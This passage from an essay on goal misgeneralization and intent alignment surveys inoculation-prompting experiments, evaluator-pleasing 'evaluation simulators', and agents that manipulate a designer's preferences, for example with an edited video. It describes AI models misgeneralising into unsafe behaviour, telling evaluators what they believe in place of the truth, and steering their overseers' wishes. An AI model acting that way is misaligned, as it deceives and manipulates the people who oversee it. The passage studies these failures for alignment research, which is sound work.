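An instruction in a prompt is also a feature of the training data, and other features correlate with it. Suppose a model learns to break into computer systems with an instruction that permits it, and this instruction appears only in security challenges. Two rules then fit the training equally well: break in when the instruction permits it, and break in when the task looks like a security challenge. The designer added the instruction to express her intent, but if the model learns the second rule, it may attack a real system that looks like a security challenge.

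Experiments with inoculation prompting have found failures of this kind. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. The researchers then added the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data and ran the training ten times. Seven of the ten models gave that name at most 1% of the time when they had no special instruction.

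With the training sentence back in the prompt, the models took on the persona close to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because the sentence asks for an unexpected character. But many of them also took it on when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even when it was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that treats the opposite instruction like the original is responding more to the sentence's surface form than to its meaning. Results varied widely between runs, and with a different inoculation sentence only very similar prompts triggered the persona, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

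How developers make the training data also matters. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. When the model had written the wrong answers itself, neither an innocent variant of the instruction nor its opposite caused wider misbehaviour. The exact instruction still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. One of the other models they tried showed no such difference when trained on its own answers.

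*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports something similar for a new word that marks a quarantined environment. On one set of questions, misbehaviour rose from 0.21 without the word to 0.51 with it. The word often set off the misbehaviour even when the sentence containing it was negated, though how strongly varied widely between runs.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal state predicts which prompts are dangerous better than comparing their wording with the original prompt does. Their inoculated models, with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the sentence used in training, with other prompts in between. Across prompts, misbehaviour had a rank correlation of 0.89 with similarity to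 the training context in the model's internal state just before it answered, and 0.67 with similarity of meaning as measured by a separate text model. For models that had learned to write in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These results suggest that a designer cannot reliably tell how her model has interpreted her prompts just by reading them, though Kwon and colleagues do not claim that the internal state causes the behaviour.

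The most promising repair is the old idea of repeating training examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of examples that did this, such as French without capitals, and repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. They gave these examples varied prompts, including some that told the model not to do the unwanted thing, and kept the inoculation sentence for the other examples. In all six set-ups, the unwanted behaviour appeared less on unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same examples under the inoculation sentence helped less.

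Text in French without capitals is equivalent to a level with the coin in the middle. The method works by separating the features in a few cases, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and somebody has to pick those cases correctly. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed examples with the unwanted behaviour in with the clean ones, leakage rose substantially.

### Wanting the coin, or wanting approval

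The designer's own feedback can be mislearned too, even if she never makes a mistake in training. Friedl and colleagues prove this for an agent that answers questions. An evaluator, who may be a person, sees some facts and rewards the answer that she thinks most likely. If $Y$ is the fact in question and $D$ is the agent's answer, the reward is

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y \text{ given what the evaluator sees,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

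An honest agent gives its own best guess about $Y$, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator believes. Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in any training version of the environment but makes some in another version. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The reasoning resembles Lemma 1, with "say what is true" replacing the coin and "say what the evaluator believes" replacing the corner.

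Their Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that is optimal throughout training is an evaluation simulator. Suppose that an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code and gets 10 of them wrong in a predictable way. An agent that always gives the true label matches her 990 times, while one that predicts her labels matches her 1,000 times, so training favours the agent that copies her errors. If she removes the 10 bad labels, both agents match her on all 990 that remain, so even perfect feedback does not favour the honest agent.

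Friedl and colleagues prove their theorems for answers, but the same problem can arise with actions. The designer who judged levels from tiny images could not tell a coin from a yellow flower. If no training level contains a flower, "get the coin" and "get what she will take for a coin" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different actions in a new level where a flower is close and the coin is far away. An agent that aims to please her would pick the flower, and she would approve. The *de dicto* reading therefore doesn't escape the problem, because "do what she wants" is as well correlated with "do what she will approve of" in training as the coin is with the end of the level.

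The theorem has the same limits as Lemma 1, and it covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that methods for reading a model's internals could provide a different kind of feedback, and the results of Kwon and colleagues give some reason to think those internals contain useful information.

In his 2023 post on the word "misgeneralization", Soares worried that an AI clever enough to understand what people want might still not act on that understanding. He expected an AI with the power to transform the world to know very well that people don't count being drugged in a cell as happiness. But the concept it uses to understand people might differ from the one that guides its actions, even if we use the word "happiness" for both. CoinRun contains a modest parallel, in that the critic assigned value to the wall but the actor ran through it, so what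 one part of a system registers need not steer another.

Inoculation prompting, however, would hardly work if a model's understanding of a prompt didn't affect what it learned to do. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. So understanding and behaviour are connected in today's models. But Soares's argument requires only that the connection be unreliable, and the Hitler persona that appears after an instruction to avoid unexpected characters shows that it is.

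### When there is no intent to match

All these methods convey an intent that somebody already has. If the designer has never compared the coin with the pit, or if her team's votes contradict each other, the agent can't learn which feature she wants, however much information it gets. An agent trying to do what she wants must still act, and it has at least three options.

An agent that is unsure what its designer wants can ask her. If it is 70% sure she wants the coin and would lose 10 by choosing wrongly, guessing loses it 3 on average, so it should ask whenever the burden of answering is less than 3 for her. At 95% certainty, the expected loss is 0.5. This calculation assumes that a right answer already exists. If she is undecided, her reply is a decision, like the one Hart's rule-maker has to make about the toy car, and not evidence of what she already wanted. She may also reply differently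 once she has seen the results, as the people who graded tweets did, and a team may reply with a list of requirements that no action can satisfy.

The agent can also try to act acceptably under every intent the designer might have. In the five-by-five grid with the coin at the top left, suppose the level continues after the agent reaches either goal. An agent that fetches the coin in six moves and then walks to the top-right corner reaches the corner on its tenth move. After discounting, it earns 5.90 if she wanted the coin and 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.87 if she wanted the corner. In the worst case, it earns about 66% of what it could have, while an agent that goes to only one of them risks earning nothing. The prudent agent in *CoinRun* did something similar when it pursued the average of its two candidate rewards.

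However, the agent can hedge only if it has enough moves to reach both corners. With a limit of six moves, it can reach only one, and either choice is worthless under one of the two intents. Considering more possible intents makes hedging harder, because eventually the list will include one that forbids whatever the agent is considering. An agent using inverse reward design becomes too cautious in the same way when it plans for the worst case.

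The remaining option is to fill the gap with norms that people already share, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield propose in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists have long known that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee and write down every circumstance. People can still do business because courts, customs and ordinary decency supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, each rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker will walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The robot has only its reward function, which doesn't penalize knocking over the vase. The two researchers argue that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply the norms that complete a contract between people.

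Norms work well as a criterion for the hospital robot, because everyone in a hospital knows that medicine is for the patient who needs it. In other cases they have the same weaknesses as the human-likeness criterion, since there is no custom about yellow gems and red lines, and somebody has to choose whose norms count.

A supporter of the intent criterion may have another worry about this option. If a shared norm determines that the robot should have gone to the patient, then the designer's intent is not all that makes the window bed a spurious cue. The supporter can answer that most designers intend others to read their instructions in the customary way, just as people who sign a contract expect the usual terms to apply. That is often true, and it keeps the norm subordinate to intent, since a designer who wants something unusual can say so. But if a designer has no such intention and people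 still think the robot went to the wrong bed, they are applying the norm directly.

### An agent that changes what the designer wants

An agent can ensure that its designer wants what it is doing either by doing what she wants or by getting her to want what it does. The second is a danger for any agent whose success depends on the intent its designer later endorses.

Suppose that an agent gets the coin in 70% of its attempts, because of the pit, and reaches the end of the level in 95%. It can also send the designer an edited video that makes running to the end look impressive, which persuades her to want that instead 90% of the time. Fetching the coin achieves what she wanted at the start 70% of the time, while running to the end and sending the video never does. But running to the end and sending the video achieves what she wants afterwards 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% of the time, so training for her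 eventual approval would favour sending the video.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give this problem a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed. In theirs, it depends on a variable $\theta$ that stands for the person's current preferences, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$. The same course of events then has several possible scores, among them

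$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_T}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at time $t$. These sums judge every step by the preferences the person had at the beginning, at that moment, and at the end. An agent that maximizes either of the last two has a reason to make her easier to please.

Judging by the initial preferences removes this reason but creates another problem. A designer who learns about the pit may sensibly stop wanting the coin, and an agent bound to $\theta_0$ would ignore that change. One could instead use the preferences she would have had without the agent's influence, but nobody can observe those, and some influence is welcome, such as telling her about the pit. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining the agent's objective and find that each one either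 allows influence that people would object to or makes the agent too cautious to be very useful. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

Verdicts that the designer recorded before training help a little here. If the video changes her mind, she can at least compare her new verdict with what she wrote in March, notice that her standard has changed, and ask what changed it. She can keep the new verdict if a fact about the pit changed her standard, but she has good reason to go back to the old one if the editing of the video did.

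### Intended and good

Even an agent that matched a clear, stable and consistent intent might do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Following intentions is better than following instructions literally, which can fulfil a request in a way nobody would want. But people can intend things that are irrational, misinformed or wrong. Gabriel also thinks technical work can't settle which values an AI should have. Because people disagree about morality, he looks for principles they could still accept as fair.

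The usual reply is that intent alignment is meant to solve only part of the problem. Christiano presented it in 2018 as the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and set aside the problem of working out what the right thing is. If a devoted human assistant works for an employer with terrible plans, it would be strange to call the problem a lack of devotion. Separating the two problems also lets engineers work on an agent's motives while people continue to argue about ethics.

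This answers Gabriel's objection if the objection is that the definition is wrong, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the part left out is just as urgent. If the designer of the hospital robot really wants the medicine to go to the window bed regardless of who is lying there, an aligned robot will always take it there, while an unaligned one might find the patient by accident.
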